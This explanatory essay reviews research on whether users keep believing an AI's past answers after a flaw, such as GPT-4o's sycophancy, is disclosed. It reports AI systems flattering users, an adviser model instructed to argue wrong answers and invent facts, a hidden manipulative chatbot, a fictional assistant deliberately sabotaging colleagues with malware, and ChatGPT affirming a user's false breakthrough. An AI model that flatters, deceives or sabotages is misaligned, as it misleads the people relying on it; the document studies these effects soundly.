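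These participants remembered, or misremembered, something they had seen. Ana only read a figure on a screen, so her memory of it may be weaker and easier to replace.

People can stop believing that a childhood event happened and still have memories of it. In one experiment that Greenspan and Loftus describe, researchers led people to believe that they had been on a hot-air balloon ride as children, and then told them the truth. Over half of those who had formed the memory withdrew it, and only one person still both believed and remembered it. The other 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept some of the memory. One of them accepted that the ride never happened but said, "I really still have images of the balloon."

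Something similar could happen with an AI's answer. Ana could sincerely tell a researcher that she no longer believes the one-year figure, yet still think of it first when a friend asks how the business will do. Researchers would not detect this with a survey question about belief.

### Forgetting where a belief came from

Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed in 1989 how quickly people can lose track of why something seems familiar. Participants read a list of names that they knew weren't famous. When asked immediately afterwards which names were famous, they used this knowledge to reject the ones from the list. A day later, they were more likely to call a name famous if it came from the list than if it was an unknown name they hadn't seen. They still recognised the name but had forgotten that it came from the list.

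Once someone has forgotten the source of a belief in this way, an announcement about that source no longer affects the belief. In April, Ana knows where the one-year figure for coffee carts came from, but by October she may remember the figure without remembering its source.

AI seems to make it harder to remember where an idea came from. Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later which ideas and texts had involved AI. People were less accurate about work that had involved the chatbot, and least accurate when they had shared the work with it, for example when the idea was their own but the chatbot wrote the text. Many people use chatbots this way. Unlike Jacoby's participants, they can often look the answer up, because chat apps keep a history. Forgetting the source therefore matters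 most when people no longer suspect that there is anything to look up.

### Does the influence grow back?

If people forget a warning faster than they forget the message it was about, their belief in the message should rise again over time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect and have argued about it for more than half a century.

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues compared American soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with soldiers who hadn't. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it, even though persuasion normally fades. Hovland first thought the soldiers had forgotten that the film was propaganda. Later tests found that people could still recall an untrustworthy source, so researchers proposed instead that the source no longer comes to mind along with the message.

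Others then struggled to reproduce the result. In 1974 Anthony Greenwald and a colleague asked whether it was time to abandon the idea of a sleeper effect. In a 1986 paper and later work with Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald instead described when the effect does appear. Across 17 experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues found it mostly when the warning came after the message and seldom when it came first. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found the same pattern of timing. They also found the effect mainly when both the arguments and the warning had made a strong initial impression, and more in people who had thought hard about the message.

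A disclosed flaw meets the first of these conditions, because the announcement always comes after the answer. It is less certain to meet the others. A user who had worked through a long, persuasive plan might qualify, but a brief news item about an "annoying" chatbot is not a strong warning, and if a warning has little effect at first, there is little effect to fade over time.

More recently, in 2021, Rebecca Grady, Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus found that people's belief in false headlines had risen again two weeks after they saw warnings about them, wherever the warning had appeared. Warnings shown before the headline remained somewhat more effective than the others. Participants saw the headlines again without any label, much as someone who reopens an old chat sees the flawed answer unmarked.

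A sleeper effect is possible after a disclosure, but it shouldn't be the default expectation. It is safer to predict that any doubt the announcement creates will be strongest in the first few days.

### When a disclosure changes what the answer meant

The processes described so far all favour the old belief. But new information can quickly overturn an impression if it changes the meaning of what a person already knows.

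Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson demonstrated this in 2015. Their participants read that a man named Francis West had broken into his neighbours' homes and taken precious things from the bedrooms. They disliked him, and their gut reactions to him were also negative. The researchers inferred these reactions from quick judgments of unrelated symbols shown after his picture. Participants then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the "precious things" were children, and their gut reactions turned positive. An equally admirable deed unrelated to the break-ins changed these reactions much less, so the reversal came from seeing the old facts differently and not just from hearing something good about him. In their 2017 follow-up, reinterpretation still worked when the explanation arrived two days after the story.

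After a version is publicly described as sycophantic, its sentence "this is a brilliant plan" looks like a symptom of that flaw rather than a verdict on the plan, and a user may find it embarrassing to re-read. The announcement doesn't change the meaning of "carts usually earn back their cost within a year." Ana should therefore find it easy to discard the praise and much harder to discard the figure, although the same version wrote both.

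The prediction also depends on the flaw. If a company announced that a version invented statistics, users would reinterpret every number in an old reply, but not the compliments. Reinterpretation might also help explain why flags on individual messages worked better than the later debrief in the hidden-puppetmaster experiment, since each flag showed people the purpose of a particular sentence. However, Mann and Ferguson studied gut reactions to a person, Francis West, and their findings may not apply to something like a line in a budget.

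### Users like answers that agree with them

A user who thought an answer was fair at the time is unlikely to reinterpret it as flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with 1,604 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

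In one study, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. The supportive replies came from the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. In the other study, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

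| Supportive AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People who got the supportive AI were about as likely as the others to describe their AI with words like "objective" or "fair". Someone who later reads an announcement that a version flattered its users may therefore believe it and still think their own conversation was an exception.

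The experiments do not show what effect an ordinary, balanced answer would have had. The comparison chatbot in the second one had instructions to call people's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so its harshness may explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues told all participants in that experiment what stance the AI had taken, but only after collecting their ratings. They suggest that people's preference may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, as it does when a friend's compliments turn out to be insincere, and leave this for others to test.

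Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the missing comparison with an ordinary chatbot. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

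Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four.

| Rating by users (1 to 5) | Accuracy first | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (ordinary) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (ordinary) |

People rated the most accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test, so extra flattery may benefit a company very little. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference, and OpenAI's trial users reportedly preferred the April update to its predecessor. Naveed and Fain also can't separate the effects of agreement from those of warmth,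 because their instructions changed both.

The effect on confidence is more relevant to old answers. People became less confident in their own opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the ordinary one. The evidence for this difference weakened once Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. If it holds, users of an agreeable model have fewer doubts of their own to build on when its flaws are announced.

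Both studies measured approval before anyone learned of a flaw, so they don't establish that liking an answer makes people keep believing it after a disclosure. The link is plausible, since a pleasant answer starts with a higher rating and gives its reader less reason to look for faults.

### Which of these processes researchers have tested with AI

Most of the evidence comes from studies of false test scores, warehouse fires and stories about strangers. No published experiment seems to have tracked any of these processes over time after a disclosure about an AI's flaws.

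| Process | Evidence from AI | What remains an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a flattering self-image | Supportive AI raised people's belief that they were in the right | Whether that belief survives a debrief |
| Relying on self-made reasons | Writing with a biased assistant shifted opinions despite a warning | Whether writing the reasons caused the persistence |
| Continued influence of a claim | A notice plus a rebuttal reversed belief in conspiracy theories | What a notice leaves behind on its own |
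| Forgetting the source | People misremembered which work involved AI after a week | Whether this stops them from using a disclosure |
| Sleeper effect | None | All of it |
| Reinterpretation | None direct, though flags on messages may work this way | Whether a disclosure changes how users read an old reply |

A fairly simple experiment could fill several of these gaps. Researchers could have people plan something with a flattering chatbot, then tell half of them about the flattery. A month later, they could ask everyone how much they still believe the chatbot's praise, figures and reasons, rating each separately. If reinterpretation and continued influence work as they do elsewhere, people who were told should mostly discount the praise but still believe the figures.

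### Corrections rarely backfire

A company might worry that an announcement will prompt people to defend their old beliefs or remind them of false claims. Schwarz (2007) reviewed attempts to correct mistaken beliefs and concluded that they often fail, even in conditions that should favour careful thought. Around that time, some researchers reported backfire effects, in which a correction strengthened the belief it was meant to weaken. One proposed cause was that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar.

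In a 2020 review, Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reported that later studies had widely failed to replicate backfire effects, even in conditions chosen to produce them. No group of people shows these effects consistently either. Brendan Nyhan, who helped introduce the idea, wrote in 2021 that false beliefs probably last for other reasons.

The experiments with AI show no sign that corrections backfired. After the debriefs, average ratings, choices and beliefs either moved toward the correction or did not clearly change. Greenspan and Loftus had to repeat the red jacket and the camera to correct them, yet their debrief removed the false memories.

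## How known errors affect trust in later answers and other systems

Suppose Ana reads the announcement, does not revisit Saturday's reply, and on Thursday asks ChatGPT where to keep the cart over the winter. She knows that ChatGPT has flattered people, so she may give the new reply less weight. She may also start to doubt her bank's chatbot, which another company built.

Researchers have studied how known errors affect trust in later answers and other systems much more than how they affect trust in past answers. Effects on later trust are easier to test because researchers can let people see a system fail, then offer them more advice from it or from another system. They measure whether people adopt the next answer, how much they bet on it, or how they rate the system. None of these experiments appears to have asked people to reconsider advice they had already accepted.

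### Advice from a model that has always been wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that repeatedly showed people that an AI was wrong and then measured whether they still followed it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up.

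In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, so those with the always-wrong adviser could tell that it had argued for four wrong answers in a row. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

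In the first experiment, the fifth question was one participants had been unsure about, and 61% of those with the always-wrong adviser still switched, compared with about 40% expected from guessing alone. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95%. This time, 21% switched to the wrong answer, which was not clearly more than chance.

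Other participants had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers.

| Fifth question | Adviser's record | Switched, after seeing the correct answers | Switched, without seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Four right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant unsure | Four wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant very sure, and correct | Four right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant very sure, and correct | Four wrong | 21% | 48% |

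People who never saw the correct answers followed an always-wrong adviser about as readily as an always-right one. Most users of a flawed model version are in this position until the company announces the flaw. Even then, they learn less than the participants who saw the correct answers. Those participants found out which four answers were wrong within minutes of receiving them, while OpenAI's users learned only that a version had tended to agree with people. An announcement would therefore probably reduce reliance by less than the drop from 89% to 61%.

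The 61% comes from only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%. It also doesn't mean that they had forgiven the adviser, since they had less knowledge of their own to set against its arguments on the fifth question. In the fourth conversation, about a question they felt surer of, the same adviser had persuaded only 35% of the people who disagreed with it. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so the result for unsure participants is probably closer to ordinary use.

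After the fifth conversation, people with the always-wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, even though most of them had just followed it. The average for people with the always-right adviser was 4.1. Similarly, the debrief about the manipulative chatbot lowered people's ratings of the advice more than their plans to act on it.

The participants also thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

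Users may find it harder to stop following a model that flatters them. Across all four experiments, flattery was the adviser's tactic most strongly linked to success. Participants whom the adviser flattered in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of ending up in agreement. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, though, so the adviser may partly have been responding to people who already seemed persuadable.

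### Can it be reasonable to keep following?

Following an adviser after four errors looks foolish, but it depends on what someone believed beforehand. Suppose a person starts out expecting an AI to be right with probability p, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from S observed answers. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the expectation should be:

(S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

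Someone who initially expects the adviser to be right 90% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten observed answers, should still expect it to be right 64% of the time after four errors. Participants' average confidence on the uncertain questions was 21%, on a scale where 0 is a pure guess, so they gave themselves about a 60% chance of being right. At that level of confidence, this person should narrowly prefer the adviser's answer. If the initial 90% had the weight of only two answers, four errors would reduce it to 30%, and the person should keep their own answer.

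So switching was reasonable only for people who already had a lot of confidence in AI. Someone who has found ChatGPT useful for years may well have that much confidence. If so, an announcement about a few days in April should change their general expectations only a little. It should still greatly change their view of the answers from those days, because the company has said that a different version produced them.

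Participants also had little at stake. They earned nothing extra for being right, and in the first experiment the adviser's fifth answer was correct half the time, so switching didn't lower their accuracy much on average.

### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make forecasts, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes it as a sharp fall in trust after a few visible errors, larger than Bayes' rule would justify.

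The opposite results could be explained by what participants could use instead of the model. Dietvorst's participants chose whether a model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay. Jones's participants had only their own answer as an alternative, and it was often little better than a guess.

The statistical model also gave forecasts without arguing for them, while GPT-4.5 could explain away its apparent mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving some people a one-line hint with the supposed correct answer instead of a conversation. After four wrong hints, 6% gave up a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 21% after four misleading conversations. When the earlier advice had all been right, 25% followed a hint, compared with 67% who followed advice from a conversation. Conversation therefore seems to make advice more persuasive, whatever the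 adviser's record.

The two studies also differed in how people should have responded. Dietvorst's model was the better forecaster, so abandoning it was a mistake. Jones's adviser had been wrong every time, so most people should have stopped listening. Both findings can be true if people overreact to a few errors by a good system and underreact to many errors by a bad one. A model version with a disclosed flaw usually falls between these cases, since most of its answers may be fine.

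Jones's fourth experiment supports part of the older finding. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants saw the correct answers.

| Adviser | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right and two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Errors reduced trust in the AI far more than trust in humans, as algorithm aversion would predict. But people trusted the AI so much to begin with that, even after two errors, it was about as persuasive as a human who had made none.

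Experiments that don't involve persuasion also find that trust drops after errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. Five answers with misleading confidence levels were enough to affect their trust in the long term. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that after a round in which trusting the AI had backfired, people trusted it less in the next round and did worse as a result. Trust can last when the system is usually right. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. They trusted an accurate model more than an inaccurate one, and their reliance on the accurate one didn't decline as the cases went on.

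### Three ways that trust fails to adjust

Biswas and colleagues tracked people's expectations of an AI after each answer it gave. Their 240 participants completed ten rounds each of correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. In every round they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The AI was a simulation with scripted answers, so the researchers controlled how often it made mistakes.

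On average, people changed their rating in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule recommends. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that the rating didn't change at all after 67.3% of the rounds. When it did change, it moved by nearly the recommended amount.

A person may learn from an answer and still leave their rating unchanged. By the formula above, someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of ten answers, should move to 73% after a correct answer and 64% after a wrong one. A person who rounds to the nearest ten would report 70 again after the correct answer. The researchers add that a person might have grown tired of moving the slider.

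Rounding probably doesn't explain everything, though. Some people never changed their rating during any of the three tasks, even though the AI's results were, on average, as far from their expectations as they were for everyone else. By the end of a task, these people's ratings were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others.

In their discussion, Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways people can fail to adjust. A person's stated belief may not change, may change in the right direction but too little, or may change while the person keeps relying on the AI as before. They did not measure how common each failure is.

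If Ana reads the announcement on Wednesday and still expects nine out of ten of ChatGPT's replies to be sound, her belief hasn't changed. If she lowers her estimate to eight out of ten when the evidence supports six, her belief has changed too little. If she lowers it to six but accepts Thursday's advice on storing the cart without checking it, she still relies on ChatGPT as she did before. A survey about trust would reliably detect only the first case, because the survey company wouldn't know what evidence Ana had or what she did next.

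Many of Jones's participants seem to have failed in the last way, since they rated the adviser as unreliable but still adopted its answer. In the grammar, travel and picture tasks, by contrast, people decided whether to use the AI mainly by how accurate they believed it was. The scripted AI in those tasks didn't argue with anyone, which may be why people acted more consistently with their beliefs.

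More evidence of errors won't help someone whose beliefs have already changed but whose habits haven't. Biswas and colleagues suggest that this person needs a clearer connection between the belief and the decision, such as a statement of how reliable the AI is on the current task.

### From one kind of question to another

A flaw often affects some kinds of answers more than others. A model's tendency to flatter matters much more when a user asks for an opinion of a business plan than when they ask how many litres are in a gallon. Ideally, users would be most wary of the kinds of answers the flaw affects most.

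People can tell to some extent which kinds of question an AI is less reliable on. In another experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, the AI answered trivia and mathematics questions, and the researchers made it confidently wrong on only one type. Afterwards, people's bets differed between the two types, so they had noticed that the AI was worse at one.

People carry some of their trust in an AI from one task to the next. In the Biswas and colleagues experiment, people who ended one task with a rating 10 points higher than others began the next task with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this link may exist because some people give higher ratings in general. The researchers expected a rational person to start afresh with each task, which seems too strict because the same AI did all three. Poor performance on one task is some evidence about the others,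 so carrying over about a third of the difference might be sensible.

The kind of mistake also affects how much people distrust a version's other answers. A study excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people judge AI as if it found the same tasks hard as humans do. As a result, they infer too much from its failures at tasks that are easy for people and its successes at tasks that are hard for them. People might therefore lose trust in a version's tax answers because it miscounted the letters in a word, even if its tax answers were as good as before. A flaw like sycophancy doesn't look like failure at an easy task, so people may distrust too few of the version's other answers.

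### From one AI to all AIs

People also extend their distrust to systems that had nothing to do with the error. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on failures in government services such as allocating benefits. Participants read about a wrong decision and then evaluated other decision-makers with similar responsibilities. A failure by an AI lowered their opinion of other AIs more than a failure by a person lowered their opinion of other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much more alike than humans are.

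Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested the same idea with moral judgments. In two experiments, 720 and 684 participants read about an assistant in an office. In one version it followed standard procedure, and in the other it deliberately installed malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

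| Assistant in the story | Group that people rated | After the neutral story | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Unnamed human | Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AI called Ezal | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Human called Ezal | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputation of chatbots and human assistants to a similar degree. In the second, it raised the rating of AIs in general by 1.1 points, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, but barely affected the rating of humans in general. The double standard in the paper's title refers to this difference. The difference may depend on the choice to compare AIs with humans in general, though, because people already have firm views about humanity that one more case of workplace sabotage is unlikely to change.

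Ezal, the AI at fault, received most of the blame. Its rating rose by 2.8 points, where higher is worse, and the rating of AIs in general rose about two-fifths as much. On a separate scale for how likely they were to act morally, AIs in general fell by only 0.2 points.

These were judgments of character after a short story about deliberate sabotage, not measures of trust in an answer. A company that announces an accidental flaw gives people less reason for moral outrage. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues that comes closer to measuring reliance. People used several algorithms for prediction tasks, and poor performance by one made them less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues would expect this, and Smith and colleagues also found that general trust in AI fell in their experiment on hidden manipulation.

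For someone in Ana's position, this kind of spillover is mostly a mistake. OpenAI's account of a badly weighted training signal in one update provides little information about a bank's chatbot, though other companies also train models on users' ratings and could make the same error. A reader can sensibly conclude that models trained on thumbs-up ratings may flatter users, but the broader conclusion that "AI lies" leaves out the announcement's useful explanation of the cause.

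None of these experiments separated trust in an AI from trust in the company that made it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) offers weak, indirect evidence about whom people blame. In a simulation, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some cases overlooked an invalid choice. People trusted the adviser less after such an error, even though the final schedule was always correct. When an AI visibly caught the mistake, their trust in the AI didn't increase. If people mainly judge whoever they deal with directly, ChatGPT's users would blame "ChatGPT" as a whole instead of a particular version, and a later version that corrected an earlier one's errors might get little credit.

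### From one version to the next

The spillover studies all compared different systems, or different tasks for one system. Whether spillover also occurs between versions of the same model can only be inferred, and the findings could support either answer.

If one AI system's errors make people distrust others that seem similar, this should happen very easily between two versions of GPT-4o, which share a name, an interface and a maker. But companies present new versions as improvements, and when they announce that they have fixed a flaw, they give users an explicit reason to treat the new version differently. A user could therefore distrust every answer given under the GPT-4o name, or assume that the problem ended with the update.

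Some evidence suggests that people expect updates to be improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), 280 people trained a simple computer-controlled player in a grid-based game by correcting its moves. After each update, they judged whether the new version was better than the old one. When an update had made the player worse overall, people who watched it replay the situation they had just corrected chose the better version only 42% of the time. Demonstrations chosen to highlight differences between the versions raised this to 73%. The researchers conclude that many participants assumed an improvement by default.

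The assumption that updates would help had some basis, because they improved general performance about 65% of the time in a group that received them automatically. These participants had also supplied the corrections themselves, so they had a personal reason to expect improvement. ChatGPT users don't know what went into an update and may be less optimistic.

People often don't notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to identify faces in historical photographs with the help of a face-recognition model. In each of eight rounds, the software used either a 2017 model or its 2021 successor. Participants weren't told which, and they had difficulty noticing the changes. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying American Civil War photographs could switch between the two models over two weeks, and developed conflicting theories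 about how the models differed.

Someone who doesn't notice a change of version will apply old expectations to the new one. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports experiments in which a more accurate update made teams of people and AI perform worse, because it was incompatible with what people had learned about the earlier version. Suppose a user knows that the old version is good with dates but poor at sums, and so checks only the sums. If an update makes fewer mistakes overall but starts to get dates wrong, the user will miss the new errors. Someone who returns to old answers can make the same mistake, checking a reply from last year for the current version's weaknesses when a version with different weaknesses wrote it.

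When people do notice a difference, their stated trust and their behavior can again differ. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied updates that changed how an AI explained its recommendations. The new explanations didn't affect how often people adopted the recommendations, but they could change people's reported trust in the model and satisfaction with it. This is only indirect evidence about flawed versions, because the study didn't test the effect of announcing that a model had become unreliable.

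A company's claims about a new version probably also affect trust. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* that people's trust depends on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. The effect of the stated figure can change once people have seen the model perform. An announcement that a version is "fixed" could therefore restore some trust, at least until users have tried it themselves. Experience may not help much with sycophancy, because people rarely recognize an answer that flatters them as an error.

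### Would a new version label reset trust?

No published experiment seems to have changed a model's version label without also changing the model. The grid-game and face-recognition studies changed the system itself, so they can't separate the effect of a new name from that of new behaviour.

If people treat a new version somewhat like a new task, the carry-over between tasks gives a rough estimate of how much a known flaw would lower trust in the next version. Suppose an announcement lowers someone's rating of the flawed version from 80 to 50. If a third or slightly more of that drop carried over, they would initially rate the next version at about 69 instead of 80. Nobody has tested whether trust carries over between versions this way, and the shared name could make the carry-over larger.

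The April 2025 rollback gave users no new label, and Altman had implied that the restored version of GPT-4o was also too sycophantic. Any users who trusted GPT-4o as much as before because of OpenAI's reassurance would therefore have regained trust too quickly. Losing trust in all chatbots would have been too broad a reaction, but it would at least have made users careful with the restored version.

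A new model name could also make companies less careful. If it were enough to restore trust, a company could rename a flawed model and regain its users without fixing much. But users would still distrust a company that had solved a problem if a new name made no difference to them.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would give people advice from a chatbot and then tell them that it had flattered them. They would then give everyone more advice from the same model, but tell some people that it came from the same version, others that it came from a corrected version, and others that it came from another company. Differences in trust between the groups would show how much trust depends on the label alone. The researchers would also have to ask everyone to reconsider the earlier advice, to measure trust in past answers. People who heard that the flaw was fixed might trust the new answers more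 and, for the same reason, feel less need to re-check the old ones.

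## What surveys and real incidents show

Surveys and real incidents come closer to Ana's situation than experiments do. In an experiment, researchers decide who receives a flawed answer and when they learn about it, whereas ordinary users may read about a flaw in the news, notice it themselves or never find out. But most of the evidence from surveys and incidents concerns trust in AI generally or the use of future answers. Evidence about answers that people already have is scattered.

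### What users report about made-up answers

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (false but plausible statements that a language model produces). Of the 187 who had used such a model, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one.

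These figures reflect general opinion about language models. The researchers asked whether hallucinations had affected people's trust in them, and respondents could answer without thinking of any particular reply from a model.

The 49% may also include people who had never noticed a hallucination. Only 68% of participants said they had noticed one, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. Among those who had, the share reporting unchanged trust could be as low as about a quarter, if everyone in the other two groups reported unchanged trust, or as high as nearly three-quarters, if none of them did. Unchanged trust can also be low trust, as with a participant who had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

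At least two people seem to have lost trust while taking the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This doubt covers all past answers equally, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to check. The other, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether but didn't mention re-checking the summaries.

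Ryser and colleagues collected the responses between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, more than three months before the GPT-4o update. Hallucinations also occur in every language model, so someone who first learns of them has a reason to doubt answers from any date, whereas news of a flawed version should mainly affect trust in that version's answers.

The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and about a quarter were students. They consider their results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, which seems optimistic because the sample was self-selected. The 49% figure is more reliable as evidence that many users report no change than as an estimate of how many do.

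### Checking new answers and old ones

Ryser and colleagues also asked whether people verify what a language model tells them. They cite two larger surveys on the same subject, the *AI Sentiment Index 2025* from the consultancy EY and a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG.

| Survey | What people reported |
|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | 38% always verify, 51% sometimes, 11% never |
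| KPMG and the University of Melbourne | 66% of employees rely on output without verifying it |
| EY | Fewer than a third of users regularly verify, and 27% in Germany |

The surveys disagree less than they seem to. In Ryser's sample, 62% of people sometimes or never verify answers, and all of them could truthfully say in another survey that they rely on some answers without checking. The 38% who reported always verifying may be too high a figure, since some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically.

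All three surveys ask how people handle answers in general, not answers whose source turned out to be flawed. A disclosure could prompt people who never check answers to check one for the first time, but it may change nothing for people who always check, because they already have independent support for the answer. People who check selectively are harder to predict. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this habit lets agreeable errors through, so a person who reread a flattering answer under the same rule would probably accept it again.

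Other surveys ask people to imagine an error. The BBC asked people in Britain how errors in an AI news summary would affect their trust, and most said that a factual error would damage it badly. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union also published research that measured the quality of AI assistants' answers about the news, not people's trust in them. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers they examined.

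That question was hypothetical and was about a summary in which the reader had spotted a mistake. People also predict their own reliance on AI poorly. In the always-wrong adviser experiment, most participants followed the adviser and then rated themselves unlikely to do so in real life. The BBC's result is good evidence that people care about accuracy, but weak evidence of what they would do after an error, and it has little bearing on whether they would still trust summaries they had already read.

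### After the GPT-4o rollback

The number of people using ChatGPT rose after the April 2025 rollback. In early August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March. This is evidence only about later use. The episode did not drive away enough people to stop the growth, but millions of users could still have come to doubt what they read in April.

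Some users were more loyal to GPT-4o than to ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the app. Many users demanded it back, even though OpenAI had publicly called it sycophantic a few months earlier, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

The protest does not show that these users had forgiven GPT-4o or never believed the disclosure. They were asking for future conversations, and a person can enjoy a model's company while doubting its business advice. Some may have thought the rollback had solved the problem, and others may never have heard of it. The protest also came from the users who cared most, so it is a poor guide to what GPT-4o's users as a whole thought.

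In one documented case, a user stopped trusting weeks of past answers. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times in August 2025 that Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, had spent about 300 hours in May discussing a mathematical idea with ChatGPT. ChatGPT repeatedly praised the idea as a breakthrough and reassured Brooks when he asked, many times, whether any of it was real. He stopped believing it after he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was extremely unlikely to be true.

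Brooks changed his mind because of another source's judgment of the particular claims, which resembled the rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments. OpenAI's announcement did not cause the change, since it came out before his conversations started and concerned a version the company had already withdrawn. Reporters chose the case because it was extreme, so it does not show how often people go back to old conversations.

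### Three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release is better evidence about past answers, because the company identified the outputs that were wrong. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an internal model. Less than 24 hours later, it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

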